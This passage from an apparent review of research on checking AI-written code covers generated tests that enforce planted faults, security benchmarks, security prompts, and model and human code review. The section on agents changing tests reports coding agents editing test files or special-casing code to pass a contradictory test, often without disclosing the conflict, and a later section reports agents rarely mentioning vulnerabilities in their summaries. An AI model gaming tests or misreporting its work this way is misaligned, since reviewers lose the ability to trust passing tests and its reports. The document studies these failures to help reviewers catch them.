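| Weak | Passes | Passes | Refuses used link | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | A test that requires a used link to work | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a test that enforced it.

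This gap arises partly because the model kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code or the six turns ran out. A fault-revealing test fails on that code, so the few in the table were still failing after the last turn. An ordinary tool would have discarded them, but the researchers kept them. A failing generated test may therefore be the most informative one, and Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report such a failure as a possible fault in the code. An agent that works until all tests pass has the same problem.

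Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required the code to raise an error, compared with 3–9% of the fault-revealing ones. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call to the function failed, and the generated test required it to fail. Someone who knows the function would immediately find that odd, so tests that require an error are a good place for a reviewer to start.

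Later changes to the projects rarely corrected these tests. The researchers followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and its test through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven tests began to detect the fault. The projects' own tests eventually caught 36% of these faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

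These percentages apply only to changes that contain a fault the existing tests miss. If the code is correct, a test that copies its behaviour is correct too. The faults were artificial and often simpler than real ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it might also more reliably follow the instruction to produce a passing test, and the study tested neither possibility.

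Such tests therefore add very little as a check before merging. In the earlier example of a project with 16 escaped defects a year, a suite that revealed 2.4–4.8% of them would still let more than 15 through, even if the team investigated every failing test.

### Tests written from the description

One possible remedy is to hide the code from the model while it writes the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested this with the same five models as Hamidi and colleagues and three of their four benchmarks. They collected the models' faulty programs and removed those that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. They then had the models write tests for the remaining programs and counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

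Models detected more faults when they received only the task description than when they also received the faulty code. The difference was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the description to a prompt that already contained the code improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. The models seem to have relied on the code even when the prompt also described the correct behaviour.

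The researchers also imitated a normal assistant session, in which the model writes the code and then the tests in the same conversation. These tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the same model wrote tests in a new conversation with only the description, they detected 25%. Telling the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or verify its own tests didn't eliminate this difference. Writing more tests didn't help either. With self-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as from the description alone but found fewer faults. Line coverage was mostly above 95% regardless of how many faults the tests detected.

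Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, so the improvement is worthwhile, but three quarters of the faults still go undetected. The programs were also small exercises with fairly complete descriptions. A real request for a password-reset feature may not specify how long the link should work, and then the model has to guess. However, deliberately vague descriptions still worked better than the full description together with the code on the one benchmark where the researchers tried them.

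Hamidi and colleagues gave the models tests whose inputs already triggered a fault, removed the expected results and had the models supply new ones from the description, without showing them the code. For suites chosen by mutation score, this raised the detection rate by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on one benchmark, the rate rose from 1% to 28.6%. The researchers conclude that even with written specifications, the suites detect at most about 30% of the faults.

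The paper also reports no change for suites chosen by line or branch coverage, and explains that only the expected results had changed. This is puzzling, because detection depends on the expected results. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures, though the low starting point agrees with the other studies.

Two smaller studies had better results. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2025) used 36 real bugs from open-source Java projects. For each bug, the researchers took the test that the developers had written to expose it, removed the expected result (the oracle) and asked a model to supply a new one. The best combination, GPT-4o mini with three example tests and the whole class that contained the bug, produced a correct oracle in 74% of the runs, meaning that the test failed on the buggy version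 and passed on the corrected one.

Here the faulty code helped, which seems to contradict Konstantinou and colleagues. One reason is that, on average, 76% of the generated tests compiled when the model received the class as well as the test's inputs, compared with 49% when it received only the inputs. A class may also contain comments that describe the intended behaviour. In one bug, for example, the code was supposed to make a "deep copy" of an object (one that shares no data with the original), according to a comment, but it reused parts of the original.

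The study's averages imply that about 83% of the tests that compiled were correct when the models were given none of the project's code, compared with about 70% when they were given the whole class. This suggests that faulty code can mislead a model here too, although GPT-4o mini's best settings show no such drop. The models are old, and the task was easier than normal testing because someone had already found inputs that exposed each bug. The study also didn't measure how often such oracles raise false alarms on correct code.

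In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) wrote a plain-language requirement for each of ten real bugs in one Java project. They asked five models, without showing them any code, to turn each requirement into an oracle, a short program meant to give the correct result for any input. The oracles agreed with a reference written by the researchers in 66–89% of test cases. For four of the five models, the oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the project's actual code, as an independent check should.

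This was a pilot study, and the researchers derived each requirement from the known correction, so it covered exactly the behaviour that the original programmer had got wrong. Requirements written in advance often don't. The percentages also count individual test cases, many of them easy, so an oracle with 89% agreement could still be wrong on the one case that matters.

| Study | Source of the expected result | Who chose the inputs | Result |
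|---|---|---|---|
| Charoosaei and colleagues | Faulty code and the change | The model | 2.4–4.8% of tests reveal the fault, 8–17% enforce it |
| Hamidi and colleagues | Faulty code | The model | 1–2% of hard faults detected |
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Description, then code in the same conversation | The model | 14% of faults detected |
| Konstantinou and colleagues | Description only | The model | 25% of faults detected |
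| Hamidi and colleagues | Description only | Inputs known to trigger the fault | At most about 30% of hard faults detected |
| Bodicoat and colleagues | Faulty class with its comments | Inputs known to trigger the fault | 74% correct in the best setting |
| Ma and Eisty | Requirement based on the correction | The researchers | 66–89% agreement with the requirement |

The studies used different faults and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. But the best results came from studies in which people had already found an input that revealed the fault or clearly stated the disputed behaviour. In a security-critical project, a person's time is therefore probably best spent on stating the requirement and finding a few dangerous inputs.

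### When an agent changes the test or works around it

Even a correct test gives no protection if the agent can alter it or special-case the solution to pass it. Special-cased code returns the expected answer for the exact inputs in the test and behaves differently for other inputs. For example, an agent could add a line to `can_reset` that returns the required result whenever `sent_at` is 1000.

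*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) measured how often coding agents edit or special-case tests that conflict with the specification. Each of its 20 small Python tasks had four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the test file or special-cased the contradictory test in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did neither in any run.

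The three models that broke the rule clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of cases, although they recognised it in their reasoning text in 95%. A note that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically reliable effect. One sentence stating that the specification takes priority over the tests worked much better. In a follow-up with seven models and 280 runs, no model edited or special-cased a test when given that sentence.

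The wording of the instructions also mattered in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Agents working alone with GPT-5.6 Luna passed a faulty test by forbidden means in 7% of cases. When a sentence in the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) used forbidden means. Ozer and Nti's instructions contained a similar sentence, which may partly explain their high rates.

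Both studies forced a conflict, so their figures do not show how often agents do this in ordinary work. But a test that enforces a fault creates the same conflict. If a team later asked an agent to make reset links expire after 30 minutes, the old test would still require the service to accept a link after 30 hours. The agent could then follow the requirement, keep the wrong limit or write code that satisfies both. A project can easily add the sentence about priority to its instruction file, but only as a supplement to other checks, since nothing enforces it.

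A merge gate that flags edited tests would catch only some of these cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three commercial coding agents, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. Special-casing leaves the test file unchanged, so someone has to notice it in the code or run tests that the agent was never given. *SpecBench* (2026) used such hidden tests on 30 larger tasks, from data parsers to operating system kernels, and found that the gap between the agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew as tasks became more complex.

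### What a human reviewer should check

The experiments suggest five questions for a person who reviews generated tests.

1. Where did the expected result come from? The reviewer should work it out from the requirement before looking at the value in the test. For the reset link, this means writing down "1,800 seconds" first and then finding 108,000 in the test. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest comparing the values with the specification or the description of the pull request. If the agent also wrote that description, the reviewer needs the original request instead, because the description may repeat the agent's mistake.

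2. Are there tests for abuse? For a reset link, these would try an expired link, a used link, an altered link and a link that belongs to another account. `can_reset` doesn't check the account at all. If no other part of the service does either, one user's link might reset someone else's password. Neither coverage nor mutation testing would show this, because both examine only code that exists. The reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

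3. What do the tests mock? A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake mail server that sends nothing. Replacing the clock is reasonable, since nobody wants to wait 31 minutes for a test. Replacing `can_reset` with a mock that always returns "yes" would make a test of the whole reset page useless as a check on expiry.

4. Has the change deleted or weakened existing tests? *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the places to look: assertions, markers that skip a test, expected outputs, fixtures (prepared test data) and snapshots (stored outputs that later runs must match). An agent can turn a failing snapshot test into a passing one by storing the new output, and the reviewer may see only a long data file that has changed. Replacing an exact comparison with a check that the result isn't empty is another easy change to overlook.

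5. Does the test fail on a deliberately broken version? The reviewer can remove the expiry check, run the tests and see whether any of them fails. If none does, nothing tests the expiry. For a bug fix, the natural broken version is the old code. The new test should fail there and pass after the fix.

The fifth question can't replace the first, because a test needs a correct expected result as well as the ability to fail. The generated test that accepts a link after 30 hours fails if someone shortens the limit, so it looks useful, but it checks for the wrong limit.

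Doing all this for hundreds of tests would take too long. Reviewers can use a script to answer much of the fourth question and a mutation tool to answer the fifth, but the first three require someone who knows what the software should do. That person can concentrate on the tests that express a security rule, and `can_reset` needs only a handful of those. The other generated tests are still useful for detecting accidental changes, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the code is right.

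None of these experiments measured human review. Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who accepts every generated test, and Hamidi and colleagues concluded from the poor results of unreviewed tests that people remain essential. Those results are a good reason to check the tests but don't show how many faults a reviewer would find. Reviewers, too, can take a test's expected result from the code, especially if they read the code first and it looks plausible.

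A direct trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could give programmers pull requests with planted faults and generated tests, randomly assign half the programmers to use the five questions, and compare how many faults each group finds and how long it takes. They should also include correct pull requests, to check whether the questions make reviewers reject good tests.

### Separate models, property-based testing and proof

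Some teams may have one model write the code and another write the tests. This can reduce shared mistakes, but only if the second model doesn't receive the code. Konstantinou and colleagues got their improvement with the same model in a new conversation, so withholding the code helps even without a second supplier. They did not test whether a different model would help further. Two models can also misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, and neither can recover a requirement that nobody wrote down.

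Property-based testing replaces individual examples with a general rule. The programmer states something that must be true for a whole range of inputs, and a tool generates many inputs to look for an exception. With Hypothesis, a tool for Python, the rule for expired links could be:

```python
@given(age=integers(min_value=1801))
def test_refuses_every_expired_link(age):
    assert not can_reset(sent_at=0, now=age, used=False)
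```

The faulty function fails this test almost immediately, and the tool then tries to reduce the failure to its simplest case, a link that is 1,801 seconds old. The main advantage is a wider choice of inputs, which could help with the roughly two thirds of hard faults that the suites of Hamidi and colleagues never triggered. One rule is also easier to review than 50 examples. But the rule is still an oracle, so if a model derives it from the faulty code, `min_value` will be 108,001 and the test will pass.

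Unlike a set of tests, a formal proof covers every possible input. A tool checks mathematically that the part of the program being proved satisfies a written specification. The faulty function fails this check if the specification requires it to refuse every link older than 1,800 seconds, but it passes if the specification contains the agent's 108,000 seconds, and the service is then as insecure as before. A person therefore has to review the specification as carefully as the expected result of a test, and make sure that the agent doesn't change it to obtain a proof.

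Proof works best when a trustworthy specification already exists. LLVM's example of a good contribution, the optimisation with an Alive2 proof, meets this condition because the original program defines what the optimised one must do, so nobody has to write an oracle. Standard cryptographic algorithms also have precise published definitions. For most business rules, such as the lifetime of a reset link, a formal specification would be about as long as the code. It is usually a better use of time for a person to write a few tests and one property from the requirement.

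## Experiments on security instructions and code review

A test or a proof can enforce a security rule only if somebody has stated it. Requests to coding agents often describe a feature without mentioning security, so the agents have to recognise the danger themselves. If agents miss the danger, a project can ask for secure code in the prompt, or have a model or a person review the result.

### How often agents write vulnerable code

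Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six coding agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 vulnerabilities, most of them from public projects. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and asked the agent to write it again. The removed code ranged from a single function to thousands of lines. The agent received a specification of what the code had to do, with no mention of security.

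In this benchmark, a solution counts as vulnerable only if an attack on it works. A grading program builds and runs the agent's version, tests normal use and then replays attacks the agent has never seen. The researchers accepted a set of tests only if the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the corrected code passed both. They also pasted lines from the correction into the vulnerable code as comments, and rejected any security test that this code then passed.

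Five of the six agents passed the functional tests on about 90% of the tasks. But the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on only 25.1%, and the others on 16.4–24.7%. So roughly seven in ten of the best agent's working solutions were still open to attack.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks, and fixed an error that the checks revealed. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. Kimi K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader.

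The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a reserved area, and secured 34.3% of those tasks. They secured only 2.4% of the tasks in which a server must refuse to contact certain addresses, and 0.7% of those in which it must withhold certain data. A missing bounds check is visible in the code, but the code may not show which data a user is allowed to see. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) argues that a low score could mean either that the agent can't write the protection or that nobody told it about the requirement.

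Wu and colleagues chose places where developers had already made a serious mistake, and they favoured complicated cases, so the 25.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, which counted as failures. Several of the researchers work for the team behind Qwen, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, though its own results were average.

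How secure the code appears depends heavily on the method used to find flaws. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, ran both static analysis and real attacks on 28,984 working solutions and got conflicting results for 36.8% of them. Static analysis missed 40% of the solutions that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those that resisted. Attacks also miss flaws. When the researchers tried variants of the attacks on some of the tasks, they broke 7.3% of the solutions that had resisted the original attack, so "secure" in these studies means that the code resisted the attacks tried.

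### Security instructions in the prompt

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for working code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 15.6 and 16.9 percentage points, and the share of solutions that worked did not fall by more than 1.5 points for any of the three. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only 1.1 points, and its share of solutions that worked fell by 3.2 points.

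That is a large improvement from one sentence. However, GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote working but vulnerable code in about 41% of the tasks, down from 64%. A team that merged every working solution would still merge a vulnerable one almost as often as a secure one.

Other trials found much smaller effects. Yu and colleagues tested a security reminder that raised the average share of secure solutions from six models by only 1.3 percentage points. It also lowered the share of working code by 1.8 points, because some programs began to reject legitimate input. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested five older models on 50 prompts. A security instruction reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8% and made almost no difference to memory allocation errors.

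The size of the effect may depend on how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, notes that a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others in BaxBench, an earlier benchmark of web applications. Wu and colleagues ran every agent at its highest reasoning effort and let it build and test its code, while the models in the other two trials answered without tools. None of the trials varied these conditions separately, so this explanation is only plausible.

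### Longer lists of requirements

A detailed list of security requirements can make code safer but also too strict. Farinha tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 28 BaxBench tasks, with and without security requirements from a manual Farinha had written. With the requirements, the share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working solutions fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure only rose from 17 to 18.

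The requirements broke six tasks that had worked before. Two contained plain programming errors. In the other four, the code was stricter than the task required. One program, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, so it rejected the functional test's password, `pass1`. Many security engineers would prefer the stricter rule. In a real project, though, such strictness could lock out existing customers or break a connection to another service, so somebody has to decide whether the new rule is acceptable.

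Farinha also tried BaxBench's own "oracle" reminder, which names the exact weaknesses that the attacks exploit. With it, 27 solutions worked, and 23 of those were also secure. BaxBench's developers call the reminder unrealistic because a programmer rarely knows in advance which attacks to expect. But a maintainer who asks for a password-reset feature knows some of the rules, for example that a link must expire after 30 minutes and work only once. The samples are small, but they suggest that specific rules like these are safer to add than a long general list.

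| Trial | Instruction | Working and secure | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One sentence | 24.7% → 46.2% | 89.1% → 87.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro | One sentence | 18.0% → 19.1% | 73.6% → 70.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, six models | General reminder | 12.6% → 13.9% | 56.9% → 55.1% |
| Farinha, 28 BaxBench tasks | Requirements from a manual | 17 → 18 | 26 → 21 |
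| Farinha, 28 BaxBench tasks | Exact weaknesses | 17 → 23 | 26 → 27 |
| Farinha, 59 short Python tasks | Requirements from a manual | 12 → 18 | 25 → 20 |

The BRACE system has a model analyse a task's risks before writing any code. It improved security on BaxBench but modestly reduced the amount of working code, according to *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026).

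In Andročec's experiment, Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. The extra paragraph reduced scanner warnings per application by about a third and nearly halved the serious warnings about the agents' own code. But it also roughly doubled the number of declared dependencies, and the number of serious known vulnerabilities in those dependencies also rose.

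One reason is that the paragraph required password hashing and secure sessions in every application. Many of the 100 descriptions had no user accounts, including one for a page that greets a visitor by name, but the agents often added login and session packages anyway. A team that pastes a standard security paragraph into every prompt will therefore have more packages to check, and would do better to leave out requirements that don't apply. Andročec counted scanner warnings, not successful attacks. The trial also can't show how many features the paragraph broke, because Andročec checked only that the applications started.

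### What a reminder cannot supply

A general security reminder doesn't include the project's own rules. One of Yu and colleagues' tasks came from OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, in which any logged-in user could once change a patient's record. The correct permission appeared only in a different file. When the models received general security advice, some of their solutions checked only that the user had logged in. Others required administrator rights, which shut out the clinicians who needed the page. One of the 18 solutions was right. When the researchers put the relevant code from the repository into the prompt, 12 of 18 were right.

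Across all 145 tasks, supplying the relevant code raised the share of secure solutions by 12.2 percentage points, about nine times as much as the reminder did. The researchers, who knew the vulnerability, had selected that code by hand. Coding agents that searched on their own found the relevant protection in only 27–36% of their runs, mostly because they searched for functions and file formats and rarely for anything related to security.

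Insecure code already in a repository can also lead an agent to write insecure code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, prepared two versions of each of 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The task was the same in both, but similar code elsewhere in the repository contained the necessary safety check in only one. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%.

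A security reminder helped GPT-5.6 Sol in both versions, but a gap remained, with 100% of solutions secure next to secure code and 68% next to insecure code. An instruction to follow the repository's structure and style widened the gap for every agent, to between 39 and 55 percentage points. This is an obvious instruction to put in a project's instruction file, but it could do real harm in old code with known weaknesses. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing existing vulnerabilities before delegating new work. Their functional check required only that the project could be built, so the trial can't show whether the reminder damaged anything else.

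### Review by a model

The first pass leaves many flaws, so a natural next step is to ask a model to find them. Blain and Noiseux collected programs that a solver called Z3 had proved to be flawed. Z3 searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose a C program reserves memory for `n` four-byte numbers and calculates the size in 32 bits. Z3 finds a value of `n` that makes the size too large for 32 bits. If `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, for example, the size should be 2³² + 4 bytes, but the result wraps round to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and tries to store more than a billion numbers there.

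Blain and Noiseux returned 89 of these programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. This is reasonable evidence that a model can write a type of flaw that it can identify in review, and that a separate review can catch some of the flaws introduced when the code was generated.

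The test doesn't show that the models are good reviewers, because every program in it was vulnerable. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The proofs treat `n` as free to take any value, so they show that some value breaks the program but not that an attacker can supply it. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool produced the findings.

A reviewer that recognises 79% of vulnerabilities could be very useful or a nuisance, depending on its false-alarm rate, which is missing. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a vulnerability. The reviewer finds about 40 of them. If it objects to one sound change in five, it raises 190 false alarms, and about five in six of its warnings are wrong. If it objects to only one sound change in a hundred, about one in five of its warnings is wrong.

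Sun and colleagues obtained similar detection rates with newer agents and a more neutral question. They asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs, and counted an answer only if it identified the specific flaw. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8% of its vulnerable solutions, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. They didn't test sound code either.

Without the question, the agents rarely gave a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned a possible vulnerability of the relevant kind in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes cases in which the warning was in the code, as a comment that the code was highly insecure for real use. A project shouldn't treat the absence of a warning in an agent's summary as a sign that the code is safe. Review has to be a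 separate step with its own question, and a harness or merge gate can start it automatically.

### False alarms

The evidence on false alarms is thinner but gives reason for caution. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked Claude Code to review nine short scripts and list no more than five security problems in each. It listed exactly five every time, 45 in total, including "dead code" (code that never runs). Some or all of the findings may have been real, but nobody checked them independently, and a reviewer that always reports the maximum gives little help in telling good scripts from bad ones. In an example from *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a model reported two types of weakness that the code didn't contain.

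Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular vulnerability, although some of them had the job of disproving such claims. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

False alarms can also damage the code. *SecReason* (2026) gave models false warnings about 15 tasks that had no vulnerability. When the models revised their code in response, functional failures rose by 5.3 to 10.7 percentage points. An agent that automatically fixes everything a reviewer reports could therefore break working software.

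A sensible rule is to require model reviewers to demonstrate the flaws they report. A reviewer that reports that a reset link never expires can write a test that uses an old link, and anyone can run it. The Linux kernel already has such a rule for assistants that look for bugs. The rule won't suit flaws that are hard to trigger on demand, but it spares maintainers many arguments about whether a plausible report is correct.

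### Programmers who use an assistant

No person took part in writing the code in the experiments described so far. Two studies published in 2023 compared code from programmers who had an early AI assistant with code from people who worked without one, and the two studies got different results.

Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks in several programming languages, such as encrypting text or storing data safely in a database. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Andročec takes this finding as a reason to test security prompts, because the assistant's default ends up in the product if the programmer doesn't state the security requirement.

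Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, which involves many direct memory operations. Students with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one, a difference the researchers considered small.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on choosing a safe method, and a programmer who doesn't know which encryption method is safe can't easily recognize a bad suggestion. Programmers writing in C make many memory errors without an assistant, so the assistant had a weaker standard to meet. Wu and colleagues' newer agents similarly did best on memory errors and worst where security depended on a decision that the code didn't reveal. However, both older studies were small, and differences between the participants or the assistants could also have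 contributed.

Neither result transfers easily to coding agents. A person who delegates a whole feature mainly reviews the finished code and spends much less time on each line than one who accepts suggestions while typing, so experiments on reviewers are now more relevant.

### Human reviewers

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break quickly.

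The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. The first received no special instructions, and the second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. The third also had a checklist with 22 questions, and the fourth had one with only the seven questions that were relevant to this change.

| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
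| No special instructions (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with a checklist of 22 questions (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with a checklist of 7 relevant questions (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

When reviewers were asked to look for security problems, the share who found the vulnerability rose from 3% to 46% for one flaw and from 21% to about 62% for the other. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of percentages. Adding a checklist made no detectable further difference, even when it pointed to the right kind of problem.

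Some participants without security instructions said they had looked at structure and readability, and others assumed that somebody else would assess security. Among those who looked for security problems, lack of knowledge was the most common reason for missing MD5. This is a good argument for assigning authentication code to an owner with the relevant knowledge, since asking reviewers to check security can direct their attention but can't make up for knowledge they lack.

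An earlier experiment by the same group had a similar result. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), many developers missed a well-known and easily visible vulnerability, but a considerable share of them found it after the researchers told them that the change contained one. Real reviewers never have that certainty, so the request in the later experiment, which specifies only what to look for, is more realistic.

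Even with the request, about half of the reviewers missed the password in the log. This supports Defra's rule that security-critical paths need a second reviewer, but only if that reviewer looks for security problems and doesn't rely on the first reviewer's approval.

The experiment probably overstates somewhat how much it helps to ask reviewers to check for security problems. People reviewed one change, knew they were taking part in a study and had no deadline for other work. If a team adds "check for security problems" to every pull request, reviewers may soon stop noticing the line. Braz and colleagues also measured only the flaws that people found, so the experiment can't show whether the request led to more false alarms.

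### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and check it too little. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes it as worsening the risks of AI-generated code, because developers who trust the output skip careful review.

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

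A reviewer of an agent's pull request is in a similar position, because the passing tests and the confident summary both suggest that the code is right. Working out the expected result before looking at them should reduce their influence, although the mammogram study didn't test this.

Labeling code as AI-written might make reviewers more suspicious of it or more trusting. Braz and colleagues' experiment can't show which, because it included neither AI-written code nor such a label. Researchers could easily design a trial in which they show every participant the same changes, label a random half of the changes as AI-written, and count both the planted flaws participants find and the sound code they reject. Until someone runs one, disclosure rules like the Linux kernel's are better justified as a way to inform maintainers than as a way to catch more defects.

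### Human and model review together

People and models have one weakness in common. Both find far more security flaws when somebody asks them to look.

| Reviewer | Request | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (Braz and colleagues) | Review the change | 3% and 21% |
| Developers (Braz and colleagues) | Look for security problems | 46% and 61% |
| Five older models (Blain and Noiseux) | Look for vulnerabilities in your own code | 79% |
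| Three current agents (Sun and colleagues) | Say whether your own code has bugs | 64–76% |
| The same three agents (Sun and colleagues) | None | 0–12% |

The models' higher percentages don't show that they review better than people, because the models reviewed their own code, most of which contained a different kind of flaw, and their false-alarm rate is unknown. The table does support explicitly requesting a security review, whether from a person or a model, and any project can easily do this.

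Models and human reviewers may well have different strengths. A model can check every change equally thoroughly at any hour and recognize many technical weaknesses. A person on the project may know that clinicians need a certain page and receptionists don't. The only participant without instructions who found the password in the log worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about this mistake. Such experience is often missing from the repository, so a model has no access to it.

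*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a model may miss the flaws it tends to write. It recommends using several reviewers based on different models.

Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of that idea for writing code, though not for reviewing it. At least one of the six agents wrote a secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), compared with 113 for the best agent alone, so using different models does help. But if their successes had been independent, all six would have failed on only about 107 tasks, and they failed on 252. All six also succeeded on 19 tasks, when independence would have produced practically none. The models share most of their difficulties, so a team shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if they were unrelated. The 44% is also a best case, since a team would still need to know which solutions were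 secure.

The same calculation isn't possible for people and models, because Braz and colleagues tested only people, while Sun and colleagues, and Blain and Noiseux, tested only models. Giving people and models the same code changes to review would show which flaws each misses. The order of the reviews would also need testing, because automation bias could keep a person who sees the model's report first from checking the code independently.

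None of these experiments measures how many defects mandatory human review keeps out when automated checks are already in place, which is the most important question for a supervised role. A trial could randomly assign each real agent-written change to automated checks alone or to the same checks plus a required human review. The automated checks should include tests, dependency scans and a model reviewer, because a comparison with no checks at all would overstate the benefit of human review.

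The trial would have to be fairly large. If 5% of changes still contain a security flaw after the automated checks, and human review catches half of these, researchers would need about 900 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also record the time reviewers spend and the sound changes they reject. So that no project has to release unreviewed code, a separate team of security experts could examine every approved change in both groups before release, without knowing which group it came from, and count the flaws that got through.

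## Agent-written changes in real repositories

Coding agents leave a large public record of their work on GitHub. Researchers can collect agents' pull requests, compare them with pull requests from people, and see which dependencies they added, what tests they contained and whether they caused bugs later. Unlike most experimental tasks, these are changes that somebody wanted and had to deal with afterwards. But nobody assigned the tasks at random, so a difference between the two groups may have little to do with who wrote the code.

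### How researchers recognise an agent's work

GitHub doesn't record what produced a line of code, so researchers look for traces that agents leave by default. Codex, Copilot and Cursor usually work on branches whose names start with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

The AIDev dataset uses such traces to collect the pull requests of these five agents. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) reports that the November 2025 version contains almost a million of them, from over 116,000 repositories. Many studies use a subset, AIDev-pop, which has the full code changes for 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Researchers often compare these with AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests. But the human ones come only from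 repositories with more than 500 stars (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, *Testing with Coding Agents*, 2026), so the two groups differ in repository popularity as well as authorship.

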